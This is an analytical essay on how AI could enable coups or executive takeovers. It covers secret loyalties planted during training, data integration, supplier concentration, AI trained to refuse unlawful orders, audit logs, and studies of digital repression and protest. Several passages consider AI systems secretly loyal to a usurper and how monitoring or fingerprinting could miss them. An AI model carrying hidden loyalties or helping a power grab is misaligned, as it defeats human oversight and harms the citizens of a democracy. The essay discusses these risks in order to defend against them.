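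Whether outsiders could make up for this depends on what they are allowed to see and how good their tools are. Forethought wants independent auditors to have access to a model's internal workings and training data, and wants companies to divide development among separate teams. It also suggests recording a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that people can later check whether anyone has altered it. This check would not detect a loyalty added during training, because the fingerprint is taken after training ends.

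### Capabilities that only one side has

Someone with exclusive access to very capable AI may be able to seize power even if the state has not adopted AI. Forethought is concerned with AI's abilities in strategic planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and it expects access to them to narrow in two ways. Rising costs may leave fewer companies developing frontier AI, and executives at those companies may reserve the strongest models for themselves on security grounds.

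The opponents of a power grab are usually about as clever as the people attempting it, which helps protect the state. Davidson described executive takeovers to Filan as long contests, sometimes lasting years, in which leaders and their opponents push back and forth. A leader with far better AI advice than the courts and the opposition could win more of those exchanges. Building up an armed force has also been slow and visible until now, but Forethought thinks automated research and manufacturing could make it quick and secret.

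More AI adoption is a partial remedy for this risk, as the parity argument implies, and a country is most exposed when only the president's staff use AI. Forethought therefore recommends releasing strategic capabilities to the public where possible, and otherwise sharing them with auditors and with legislators from several parties. It would give hacking capabilities first to the people who protect critical systems, much as Project Glasswing did.

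Forethought wrote in April 2025 that AI was too limited to help significantly with a coup. That argument became much weaker for hacking when Claude Mythos appeared a year later, although being able to break into a computer is still far from being able to command an army. AI's ability to persuade has also improved quickly. Davidson said he was surprised by studies that placed AI close to the most persuasive humans, though they tested arguments on strangers, not attempts to win over a colonel. He expected strategic planning to lag because political plans don't provide quick, clear feedback for training a model.

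Mythos also showed how long a few people can hold a capability that others lack. According to Forethought, an executive order now gives at least some parts of the US government privileged access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. There are good security reasons for this, but it favours the executive branch, and Forethought notes that legislatures often lack both access and technical capacity.

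### Merged records in the United States

The auditor and the man in the president's office both depended on one system that could search every ministry's records. Governments have sound reasons to want such a system, and the United States has moved towards one. On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, which directed agencies to give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records and software, and to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated aim was to cut duplication and catch fraud and overpayments. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, had estimated that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year.

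Opponents sued under the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally forbids agencies to disclose a person's records without consent but makes an exception for staff who need them for their work. In the spring of 2025 a federal judge in Maryland blocked the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the president's cost-cutting team, from most access to personal records at the Social Security Administration. In June the Supreme Court, with three justices dissenting, let the team have the records while the case continued. The tax authorities had meanwhile agreed to help immigration officers find people, and gave them the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers before another federal judge halted the practice in November.

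Officials also tried to act as a check. The Treasury's most senior career official left in January 2025 after a dispute over giving DOGE staff access to the federal payment system. In August the Social Security Administration's chief data officer filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that DOGE staff had copied records on more than 300 million people to a cloud server without independent oversight. The agency replied that it stored personal data securely and knew of no breach. The public learned of the alleged copying through the complaint, but only after the fact.

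These disputes show how quickly a president can widen access to records that separate agencies used to guard, and that courts may take months to decide whether that is legal. The disputes concerned privacy, spending and immigration, and the order itself was not about AI. None of them shows anyone using merged records to take or keep power. AI makes this access more dangerous because it makes merged records much easier to use. Without AI, a team of analysts might need weeks to find every judge with an unpaid tax bill, and some of them would wonder why anyone wanted to know.

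### Estonia's separate registers

Estonia connects its government databases without merging them. Since 2001 its agencies have exchanged data through a system called X-Road. If the tax office needs a citizen's address, it sends a request to the population register. A server at the tax office signs and encrypts the request, and a server at the register checks that the tax office has permission to request that item, then sends back only the address. Both servers keep a log. The law forbids agencies to set up separate databases to collect the same data. Citizens can look online at many of the queries that officials have made about them.

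This arrangement could do much of the fraud checking that the American order was meant to enable. A benefits office can check whether a claimant is dead without holding a copy of the death register. A usurper who captured one Estonian agency would get that agency's records and permissions, and would leave traces in other agencies' logs.

X-Road still has shared parts. Officials and citizens identify themselves with state-issued digital identities, and in 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 identity cards, all from one supplier. Estonia had to suspend the cards' certificates until their holders updated them. An AI assistant could also undo much of the protection that separate databases give, without merging them. If one office had an assistant with permission to query every register, the office could see as much as it would with a merged database, and the only remaining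 barriers would be the assistant's permissions and the people who read the logs.

Estonia has not suffered a seizure of power since it regained independence, but that is weak evidence about the effect of X-Road, its data exchange system, because the country also has strong courts and a free press. A safer conclusion is that a government can get most of the administrative benefit of linked data while letting the agency that holds each item decide whether to release it.

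### One supplier, several, or a foreign one

Separate databases help less if every agency runs the same AI model on top of them. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' paid use of large language models through programming interfaces in 2025. The paper warns that such concentration could make many organisations fail at once. The figure covers businesses, so government use may be more or less concentrated.

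Forethought recommends that governments buy critical systems from several independent providers. Davidson suggested that weapons manufacturers have not staged coups because soldiers operate the weapons and several manufacturers would have to collude. Even if robots replaced the soldiers, having several AI suppliers might still make collusion necessary. The suppliers must be independent throughout their supply chains, because three drone companies that all design their software with one laboratory's AI are effectively one supplier.

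Even when suppliers are truly independent, whether having several helps depends on how much of the force a usurper needs. Suppose, as an invented example, that each supplier has a 5% chance of being disloyal. A state with one supplier then has a 5% chance that all its systems are disloyal. With three suppliers of equal size, the chance that at least two are disloyal is only about 0.7%, but the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to about 14%. Three suppliers are therefore far safer than one if a usurper needs most of the force, but more dangerous if a third of it is enough.

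Which case applies depends on what the other systems do. Davidson told Filan that 10% of an automated army could carry out a coup if the other 90% did nothing by default in a constitutional crisis. That default would favour the attacker, even though it might seem cautious. So a state that spreads its purchases also has to decide in advance who can order the loyal systems to defend parliament.

Buying from several suppliers can also make it easier for a government to replace one that refuses a demand, as a dispute early in 2026 showed. The US Defense Department had signed contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. It then demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to give up limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department argued that a private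 company should not set military policy. President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

Both sides had a point about who should decide, and nobody in the dispute was trying to seize power, but the same mechanism would apply if someone were. When a government can choose among suppliers, no single company can coerce or restrain it by refusing to supply AI. Having several suppliers therefore makes a state less vulnerable to a seizure of power by a company's leadership, but may make it slightly more vulnerable to one by the president. Forethought points out that government contracts often require suppliers to keep no data, so even a supplier willing to refuse may not know what its models are doing.

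Most countries buy AI from abroad, and the supplier or its government can cut them off. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* cites Elon Musk's control over Starlink satellite internet in Ukraine as a preview of this leverage. Canada has committed $2 billion to national AI infrastructure, but American cloud companies, which are subject to American law, operate key facilities. A foreign power could help a friendly faction take over by withdrawing service from the ministries resisting that faction.

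Dependence on foreign suppliers might also hinder a usurper. If a general overthrew an elected government, a supplier could shut down the systems he had captured. A democracy should not count on this, since the supplier's government would follow its own interests and might prefer the general. Just Security says that at most a handful of states could become fully self-sufficient, and recommends agreements among trusted partners that guarantee access, modeled on the oil reserves that industrial countries pooled after the 1973 crisis. Estonia similarly keeps copies of vital registers in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the site embassy-like protections. Neither measure helps if the person seizing power is the one who gives orders to the suppliers.

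### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If the danger is that AI systems do not refuse orders, an obvious remedy is to train them to refuse some. Under a proposal called law-following AI, developers would train government systems to obey the law as well as instructions. Some companies already write similar rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the behaviour Anthropic trains Claude to show and explicitly covers power grabs. Anthropic wants Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures have always needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes, though OpenAI said its production models did not yet fully follow the document.

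*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary in the California Law Review, compares Claude's rule with conscientious objection by soldiers, doctors and pharmacists. But whoever controls a model's training can change what it refuses, whereas a general cannot quickly change a soldier's conscience. The rule is therefore weakest against the company's own leadership, and against any government that can compel the company or train a model of its own.

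Unlawful orders are also hard to recognise. In a constitutional crisis the president and the court may each claim that the law supports them, and an order to "secure" parliament may come with a plausible legal opinion. Forethought considers training AI to follow the rulings of a committee or court, but notes that this could let the committee itself stage a coup. Since a leader may change the law before acting, Anthropic tells Claude to consider whether a process is fair, open and accountable, not only whether it is legal.

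Giving a model that much judgement raises a serious objection. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of the good of society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. A model that withheld cooperation from a lawful government because its developer disliked the policy would itself be a private check on elected power. Narrow rules against the most obvious abuses avoid most of this problem, but a leader who takes power in small steps may never trigger them.

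Refusal by an AI also replaces only half of the protection the treasury clerk provided, because a clerk who refused could also call a newspaper. Anthropic's absolute prohibitions, including the one on helping with an illegitimate seizure of extreme power, restrict Claude's own actions but do not require it to prevent others from doing the same things. Forethought has proposed that AI systems alert independent bodies when somebody asks for help with a coup, which would restore disclosure as well.

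We can use the earlier arithmetic to estimate how good such alerts would have to be. Suppose a plotter replaces 45 of his 50 accomplices with copies of one AI model. Like monitors that share one model, the copies will tend to miss the same plots. If the copies together report the plot with probability *x*, it stays secret with probability 0.77 × (1 − *x*). To lower that to 0.08, the probability with 50 human accomplices, *x* has to be about 0.90. A model that reported half of all plots would leave the plotter a 39% chance of secrecy, nearly five times his chance with 50 people.

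Logs may be a better safeguard than the model's own judgement. Every instruction to an AI system can leave a record, unlike a conversation between two officers. Forethought therefore thinks AI staff are in principle easier to audit than human staff, and wants governments to keep complete logs of their AI use and automatically pass suspicious entries to courts or legislative committees. If those bodies hold copies that the president's office cannot alter, replacing a clerk with software might raise the chance that a plot is exposed. In the opening example, though, the man in the president's office could read the log himself, and he used it to find the auditor.

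## Whether rulers or civil society gain more from AI

An auditor and an official in the president's office may use the same AI software, but the official can do more with the answers. He may be able to suspend her account and hold back a court's budget, while she can only report what she finds. Civil society, meaning the newspapers, unions, charities and campaign groups that citizens run, usually has even less to work with than an auditor. A campaign group can pay for the same language model as the interior ministry, but the ministry also has tax files, thousands of staff and the legal power to demand more data.

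Economists call two things complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. A tractor is worth more to a farmer with a hundred hectares than to someone with a vegetable garden. Complementarity here is how much more a technology is worth to an actor because of what that actor already has, such as government data.

Some simple algebra shows when this tips the balance. Let R₀ and C₀ be the strength of the ruler and of civil society before AI, and let A be the level of AI that both can buy. Each side's strength then becomes

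R = R₀ × (1 + k_R × A)

C = C₀ × (1 + k_C × A)

where k_R and k_C measure how much a unit of AI adds to each side, given the data, staff and legal powers it has. The ratio R/C rises with A whenever k_R is larger than k_C, and falls whenever it is smaller. Suppose the ruler starts at 120 and civil society at 100, and AI adds 50% to the ruler's strength and 20% to civil society's. They end at 180 and 120. Civil society is stronger than it was, but the ruler's advantage has grown from 1.2 to 1.5.

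To show that AI favours rulers, one needs evidence that it increases their capabilities by a larger proportion than civil society's. It is not enough that governments are bigger, because starting strength doesn't affect which way the balance shifts. For example, AI might let a watchdog with two researchers read 5,000 contracts a year instead of 50, while a ministry with a thousand analysts only doubles its output.

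### Chu, Chang and Lin's model

In *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, Chu, Chang and Lin (2025) argue that AI hinders democratization even though rulers and civil society groups can both use AI and information and communication technology, such as the internet and mobile phones. Which side benefits more depends on what they call "technology complementarity". They think this generally favours the government, because it is more likely to have access to administrative big data, the records a state collects as it taxes, treats, pays and polices people.

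They also draw on the idea of a corridor from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), which compares the power of the state with the power of society. If the state is much stronger, rulers can do as they like. If society is much stronger, the state can't enforce its laws, and clans or militias may settle disputes instead. Liberty survives in the corridor between the two, where each side is strong enough to check the other and their rivalry makes both more capable.

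An invented example shows how complementarity relates to the corridor. Suppose a country is in the corridor as long as neither side is more than one and a half times as strong as the other. AI again adds 50% to the ruler's strength and 20% to civil society's, so the ratio of the ruler's strength to civil society's rises by a quarter, whatever it was before.

| Country | Ruler's strength relative to civil society | Ratio after AI | Position |
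|---|---|---|---|
| Secure democracy | 1.0 | 1.25 | Stays in the corridor |
| Fragile democracy | 1.4 | 1.75 | Leaves the corridor |
| Authoritarian state | 2.0 | 2.5 | Moves further from it |
| State too weak to enforce its laws | 0.6 | 0.75 | Enters the corridor |

Chu and colleagues prove that if the complementarity assumption is true, advances in AI and ICT let rulers in authoritarian countries and fragile democracies control civil society better, and democracy erodes. They offer this as an explanation for recent events in some fragile democracies.

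The direction of the result depends on the assumption about who gains more from AI. If AI added 50% to civil society's power and 20% to the ruler's, the fragile democracy's ratio would fall from 1.4 to 1.12, and it would be safer than before. The proof is still useful because it shows that a modest difference in gains can matter a great deal to a country near the edge of the corridor. The example also suggests that a secure democracy may face the same risk, but from further away. Under the original assumption, a second advance of the same size would take its ratio to 1.56 and out of the corridor, unless its citizens organised in response, as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect in a healthy case.

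The weak state in the last row shows that a gain for rulers can sometimes be good for liberty. A government that can't collect taxes or protect a courthouse may need more power before anyone can usefully constrain it.

### The cross-country test

Chu and colleagues also proposed three hypotheses and tested them statistically. They conclude that advances in AI and ICT over the past ten years have hindered the development of democracy in many countries. Their summary gives the direction of this effect but not its size, so an index designer cannot take a number from it. Chang (2025) lists the article in his CV as a "Perspective", a type that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* uses for viewpoints on a field.

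Combining AI with older technology makes the finding much harder to apply to AI alone. Governments had far more internet connections than AI systems for most of that decade, and chatbots reached the public only in late 2022. Suppose a combined measure is the average of an ICT score and an AI score, a 10-point rise in ICT lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point, and AI has no effect. If countries differ only in ICT, each extra point on the combined measure will go with a 0.2-point fall in the democracy score. A researcher who used that figure to predict the effect of a 10-point rise in AI would expect a 1-point fall, when the true effect is zero.

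The error could also go the other way. The political scientist Ian Bremmer writes in a Dhaka Courier essay that two decades ago the internet was giving people more information than they had ever had, which shifted the advantage towards citizens and open political systems. He thinks the momentum in AI now lies with closed models that centralise power. If he is right about both, a combined estimate would understate the harm from AI, because the benefits of the internet would partly offset it.

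Reverse causation is an even more serious problem for any comparison of this kind. A president who intends to silence his opponents has a reason to buy surveillance software first, so adoption would rise before democracy fell even if the software did nothing. A third event could also cause both. The Covid-19 pandemic, for example, led many governments to collect more data and assume emergency powers at about the same time. A convincing estimate requires variation in adoption that is unrelated to a leader's plans, such as a supplier's decision to enter one region before another. Without that, the finding is better evidence that AI, ICT and democratic decline occur together than that AI causes the decline.

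Even a sound estimate based on democracy scores would measure a state's vulnerability to seizure only indirectly. These scores fall when a government harasses journalists or fills an electoral commission with loyalists, which are often steps in an executive takeover. But a ruler with more control over civil society may also be harder for soldiers to remove. Complementarity therefore predicts more vulnerability to an executive takeover and, probably, less to a coup against the government.

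### Rulers who act first

Civil society and its rulers also respond to each other, which a comparison of their strengths misses. Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu built a game-theoretic model in which each side anticipates the other's choices. In their 2022 summary, *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, they argue that people tend to look at how governments treat protesters already in the street, but that digital technology matters more for preventive repression. This includes surveillance, censorship and similar measures that stop opposition groups from forming.

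In Dragu and Lupu's model, a government expects new technology to make it easier for its opponents to organise, so it spends more on using the same technology to stop them. They predict that as technology improves, authoritarian governments will practise more preventive repression and get better at it. Their example is Egypt, where activists used social media in the protests that brought down Hosni Mubarak in 2011. His government had been poor at digital surveillance. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government learned from this, and when they wrote, Egypt had not had a similar movement in ten years.

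Egypt is weak evidence for the role of technology, because Sisi's security forces also killed hundreds of protesters in Cairo in August 2013 and imprisoned many of his opponents. Dragu and Lupu say only that preventive repression may be part of the reason. They also cite China, where most protests were small and aimed at local officials. But preventive repression evidently doesn't stop every movement. In November 2022, months after their summary appeared, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign.

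Anticipation alone does not favour the ruler. In a textbook contest model, each side chooses how much effort to spend, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effective effort. When both sides choose their best level of effort, the result is

P(ruler prevails) = (a_R × V_R) / (a_R × V_R + a_C × V_C)

where V is how much each side has at stake and *a* is how effective the technology makes its effort. A ruler who would go to prison if he lost might have three times as much at stake as the organisers of a protest. If the technology serves both sides equally well, he prevails 75% of the time. Doubling both values of *a* leaves his chance at 75%. If AI instead multiplies the ruler's effectiveness by 1.5 and his opponents' by 1.2, his chance rises to about 79%. In this version, too, the ruler gains only if the technology is worth proportionally more to him. Models in which he moves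 first, or can outspend groups that have barely formed, may produce a larger advantage.

Preventive repression can make an executive takeover easier because citizens are among those who defend against one. A government that has already broken up the unions and student groups that would have protested can close parliament with less risk. Protest counts would make such a country look calm. Dragu and Lupu suggest that preventive repression may also help explain the global decline in killings and torture by governments, since these are most likely during mass protests.

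### What a dictator can know

Both models assume the ruler can work out his best move. In *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, Félix, Duarte and colleagues criticize most economic theories of autocracy for making this assumption. Those theories focus on equilibria, where nobody would gain by changing course, and so overlook what dictators, their supporters and their opponents don't know. For example, a dictator has trouble finding out who is loyal because everyone around him has a reason to claim loyalty.

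To explain how AI could hinder democratic transitions or the overthrow of incumbents, Félix and colleagues combine work on dictators' knowledge with the economist Gordon Tullock's account of revolutions. Tullock argued that everyone shares the benefits of a successful revolution, while each participant personally bears the risk of joining. One more person in a crowd of 50,000 hardly changes the outcome, so the decision to join depends largely on the chance of punishment. If cameras and phone records raise a marcher's chance of being identified from 1% to 20%, many people will stay home even if they hate the government as much as before.

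All three groups of researchers expect AI to help rulers, but for different reasons. Chu and colleagues expect a ruler to gain because he holds more data, Dragu and Lupu because he acts before a movement forms, and Félix and colleagues because AI might reduce his ignorance. The framework from Félix and colleagues is the most relevant to coups because it is the only one that explicitly covers the overthrow of incumbents and the coalition that supports the ruler. It is theoretical and does not estimate how much AI helps.

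If the dictator's problem is ignorance, AI helps only if it gives him accurate information. The abstract of a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), gives a reason to doubt that it will. Citizens who fear punishment hide what they think, so the more a government represses people, the less useful information its data contain and the worse an AI trained on those data performs. In the earlier formula, repression lowers k_R.

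### Is government data really an advantage?

The dilemma limits some kinds of data more than others. People can avoid criticising the president online, but they can't easily avoid paying tax, carrying a phone or visiting a doctor. A government that wants to know which colonel secretly despises the president may learn little from his messages, but it can still find out who visited him on Sunday and whether his mortgage is overdue. Chu and colleagues' assumption is therefore more convincing for finding and pressuring people than for judging their loyalty.

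*Using artificial intelligence to improve governance and public services in Africa*, a 2026 review, supports the assumption in general terms. It reports that AI lets governments combine records that ministries used to keep apart and analyse patterns in citizens' behaviour, with the aim of improving health care and social protection. Civil society groups have no equivalent records to combine.

Rulers also have legal power over the companies that build AI, so they can demand information that campaign groups cannot. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, reports that since March 2022 China has required large platforms to file details of any recommendation algorithm that could affect public opinion or "social mobilization", and to update the filing when the system changes. The first published batch included filings from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According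 to the article, this control is centralised on paper but less complete in practice.

Mistakes reduce what a ruler gains from data. The political scientist Jason Anastasopoulos disputes the idea that AI automatically strengthens authoritarian rule and points to false positives (ECPS, *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*). If a ruler screens a whole population and active opponents are rare, most of the people his software flags will have done nothing. Arresting all of them would create many new opponents, possibly including the families of officials and officers whose support he needs.

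The Peace Research Institute Oslo commentary *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* also rejects a general autocratic advantage, and attributes differences in outcome to institutional capacity, civil society and how a country adopts AI. Some data on digital government fit that view. *Digital governance, anti-corruption and political stability*, which compared countries over time, found that the effect of digital governance on stability depended on context. In one group of countries the estimated effect was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero. If better records reliably gave rulers more control, one might expect more consistent results. But the study measured digital government, not AI, and a country can be stable because its citizens are content with their democracy or because they fear their dictator.

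The best-controlled evidence comes from a very different setting, Wikipedia. *The AI Democratization Paradox*, published in *Management Science*, studied machine translation there using a natural experiment, in which outside events determine who gets a technology and when. Volunteers in more than 100 languages received the tool and wrote substantially more articles without losing quality or readers, but well-resourced communities captured a disproportionate share of the gains. A tool available to all can therefore favour those who already have more. However, unlike speakers of a small language, who lose nothing when a bigger Wikipedia grows faster, an opposition party is worse off when the interior ministry's advantage over it increases.

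### When rulers no longer need citizens

AI might also weaken civil society by replacing the work that gives citizens their bargaining power. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews explanations of why elites agreed to share power. Rulers who needed mass armies and war taxes often gave people the vote in return, and most European universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. Industrial economies' need for educated workers also gave those workers leverage. The review found less support for the idea that elites shared power because they feared an armed public.

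If machines do the fighting and much of the work, a ruler has less reason to bargain with citizens. Von Knebel concludes that large-scale automation of labour and rising inequality threaten democracy most, and that automated armies and cheaper repression add to the threat. His argument concerns AI far more advanced than most governments use today, and it rests on historical explanations that scholars still dispute. If he is right, giving campaign groups better software would not restore the bargaining power citizens had lost.

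### What would help civil society gain more

A government can narrow the gap by raising what AI adds to civil society or limiting what it adds to the ruler. Estonia's separate registers limit the ruler's gain because no office holds all the records that an AI system could search. In the earlier example, cutting the ruler's gain from 50% to 20% would leave the ratio unchanged even if civil society gained nothing more.

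Open data laws help civil society. Ukraine's volunteers can check tenders because the state publishes them, so better software makes the volunteers more effective without any help from a ministry. But governments choose what to publish, and contracts and budgets are much easier to release than police queries or military appointments. Publishing personal records in full would help stalkers and foreign spies as well as journalists.

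Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would at least let an opposition newspaper work without permission from a supplier that the government can pressure. Bremmer's essay, which also appeared in the Oman Observer (2025), claims that the worst outcomes can be avoided only if decentralised open-source models prevail. Independence from suppliers matters because companies are also part of the contest between rulers and civil society. Cupać, Schopmans and Tuncer-Ebetürk (2024), in *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe technology corporations as a new quasi-governing class. However, even a capable open model gives a newspaper no access to the interior ministry's files, and the ministry can download the model too.

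Giving auditors, courts and opposition legislators independent access to government records would therefore do more to offset complementarity, because they would then have the data that makes AI more valuable to the ruler. They could use sensitive files that a state would be right not to publish. As with logs of AI use, they would need copies that the executive cannot take back.

There is little evidence that civil society was catching up by 2026. Kerley (2024), in *AI for Civil Society*, warned that the spread of AI in public life was far from guaranteed to benefit democracy, and the projects that George and Klaus surveyed two years later were still fragmented. Some groups have clearly gained, such as the journalists who search satellite images for illegal mines, but nobody appears to have measured whether they gained more than the governments they monitor. A suitable test, from Nasi's *When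 is AI democratic?* (2026), is whether AI redistributes power and makes relations more equal. The number of charities using chatbots would be very weak evidence of either.

AI may also weaken civil society's main weapon, publishing evidence that people believe. In a Carnegie Endowment (2026) survey of Californians in the summer of 2025, only 8% were very confident they could tell real online content from fake. A minister caught on tape ordering police to seize ballot boxes can now claim the recording is a forgery. A newspaper with excellent software might establish that it is genuine, but would still have to persuade readers who have heard the minister's denial.

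## What studies of surveillance and unrest have measured

Some researchers have measured whether people protest less where the state has more technology for watching and censoring them, a narrower question than whether rulers or citizens gain more from AI. Protest matters here because a crowd can stop a seizure of power or help set one off. The most careful evidence comes from Chinese cities in the 2010s.

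### Facial recognition in Chinese cities

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, collected almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and picked out those that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One contract, from 2018, called for a system covering at least 30 million people. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database built from news reports, which recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

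Police buy facial-recognition AI in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out a set of values is), its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of this software in the next quarter. The places with the most police AI therefore tend to have more unrest whether or not the software works, so a simple comparison between places would be misleading.

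Beraja and colleagues got round this with the weather. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm over one city and a clear sky over another can decide which of them has a protest, for reasons that have nothing to do with local politics. An algorithm searched combinations of 18 weather measures and unrest elsewhere for those that best predicted local unrest. The researchers then asked whether "conducive" weather produced as much unrest in prefectures that had already accumulated a lot of police AI. In simplified form, they estimated

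Unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × W + β₃ × (W × AI) + other factors

where W is how conducive the weather is and AI is the prefecture's stock of police contracts up to the previous quarter. The last β measures an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. In the baseline estimate β₂ is 0.92 and β₃ is −0.23, so the effect of conducive weather is 0.92 at an average level of police AI and 0.69 at one standard deviation above it. In other words, the extra AI removes about a quarter of the effect.

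The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from no reduction to a reduction of about half. In two of the four versions of the analysis, it is significant only at the looser 10% level. The reduction was larger where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Beraja and colleagues describe that reduction as half, though their coefficients imply about 60%. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which suggests that the software matters.

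Although the weather is close to random, cities do not acquire AI at random, and a well-run city might buy more AI and also have calmer residents. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis with facial-recognition contracts signed by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, and found that this AI had no detectable effect on how people responded to the weather. The check is reassuring but not decisive, because the estimates for police AI and other AI differ by only about one and a half standard errors if the two are independent. Past unrest and local politicians' career incentives did not explain the result either.

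The design measures how much police AI weakens the effect of a trigger on unrest, not how much it lowers total unrest. In average weather, one standard deviation more police AI is associated with only about 0.15 fewer events per quarter, in prefectures that average 2.4. That figure isn't a clean causal estimate, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. Interviewed for Dizikes (2023), *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, Beraja said the result suggests that the technology "is effective in chilling unrest". That is a fair summary for unrest that depends on the weather. Beraja and colleagues note that such unrest may reflect marginal grievances. People who would protest in bad weather may be harder to deter.

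Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI contributes to the state's power to coerce, not that China's political stability is "primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)". None of their outcomes is a coup or an executive takeover, but one side result bears directly on the officials whose refusal might stop a seizure. A year after buying facial-recognition AI, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Beraja and colleagues did not study whether any of the patrol officers who were not hired would have refused an order, but this is one of the few measurements of AI reducing the number of people a security force hires.

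### Digital repression across dictatorships

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) covers dictatorships worldwide from 2001 to 2017. Its index combines six expert ratings of how much a government censors, monitors or shuts down social media, filters or shuts down the internet, and replaces social media with platforms it controls. None of the ratings measures AI, and a government can score high by switching off the mobile network, which takes no AI and little skill.

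One study found that when a dictatorship's digital repression score rose by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of at least one anti-government protest of 50 or more people in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58%. Cambodia fits the pattern. After mass protests over the 2013 election, the government temporarily blocked Facebook, set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet and took wide powers over telecommunications companies. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. The government also used brute force, so it is unclear how much the digital measures contributed to the decline.

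Digital repression was also associated with more physical repression, meaning torture and political killings. This is hard to reconcile with Dragu and Lupu's suggestion that preventive repression helps explain why governments kill and torture less. Frantz and colleagues think surveillance helps a government identify whom to hurt, rather than simply replacing violence, and cite Egypt, where a phone-hacking campaign led to the arrest of at least 33 opposition figures. Many of the ratings of digital and physical repression come from the same project's country experts, whose general impression of a government could influence both. The researchers also checked the result against a separate measure of physical repression.

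Frantz and colleagues studied the outcome closest to a seizure of power, the collapse of a dictatorship. When they compared dictatorships with one another, a digital repression score one point higher was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average risk of 3.7%. The result was no longer statistically significant under two other standard methods. When they looked at changes within each dictatorship over time, the effect was close to zero and not significant.

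The study could have missed a real effect, because dictatorships rarely collapse. Its sample contains only 41 collapses in roughly 1,080 regime-years. If half of those years had heavy digital repression and half had light, the two collapse rates would have to differ by about 2.3 percentage points before anyone could reliably tell the difference from chance, even if every year were independent of the others. A study of this size would probably miss a one-third reduction in the risk of collapse.

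Regime collapse also differs from a coup. It includes regimes that lost elections and leaves out some cases in which soldiers removed a leader. The list of regimes that Frantz and colleagues use treats Zimbabwe's as unbroken from 1980, though the army forced out Robert Mugabe in November 2017 and his party stayed in power. That outcome would not show whether a technology had helped Mugabe or the generals.

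### Protest that continues anyway

China has many protests, which would be surprising if surveillance worked. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) has logged them since June 2022. It draws on news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media, where a machine-learning tool from the Taiwanese organisation Doublethink Lab helps find posts. Its count rose from 3,704 events in 2024 to 5,343 in 2025, according to Freedom House's *Protests, censorship increase as labor disputes over unpaid wages reach new peak*.

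Freedom House's count then dropped to 846 events in the second quarter of 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier. The third-quarter count was 948, still 33% fewer than a year earlier, as the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) reported in *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計：Q3爆948起抗議 工人主導、廣東居首*. Freedom House staff attribute much of the drop to censorship. On 12 February 2026 China's internet regulator told platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese TikTok, then fell by half. If Freedom House relied entirely on such posts, that alone would explain a drop of about the size it recorded. The actual number of protests may therefore have fallen a little, stayed level or even risen.

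PRIO's commentary of June 2026 relies partly on the monitor's data to argue that dissent kept rising as digital control deepened. Kevin Slaten, who co-wrote the commentary, leads the monitor's research, so the two are not independent sources. The monitor's data showed a rise up to the end of 2025, but the latest figures no longer do. The 2026 drop is not evidence that surveillance prevents protests either, because the count would also fall if censors hid them.

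The monitor also counts only a fraction of China's protests. Its staff estimate that the country has about 100,000 collective protests a year, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *自由之家：中國第3季爆發近千起抗議事件* (2026). On that estimate, the monitor counted about one protest in twenty in 2025, its record year.

Even so, thousands of protests a year are compatible with the result from *AI-tocracy*, because Beraja and colleagues estimated how much unrest there would have been without police AI, while the monitor counts only the protests that occurred. Suppose a city has 1,000 serious grievances, which would lead to 400 protests without facial recognition and 300 with it. If a property slump doubles the grievances, the city will have 600 protests with facial recognition, which is more than before the slump but 200 fewer than it would have had without it.

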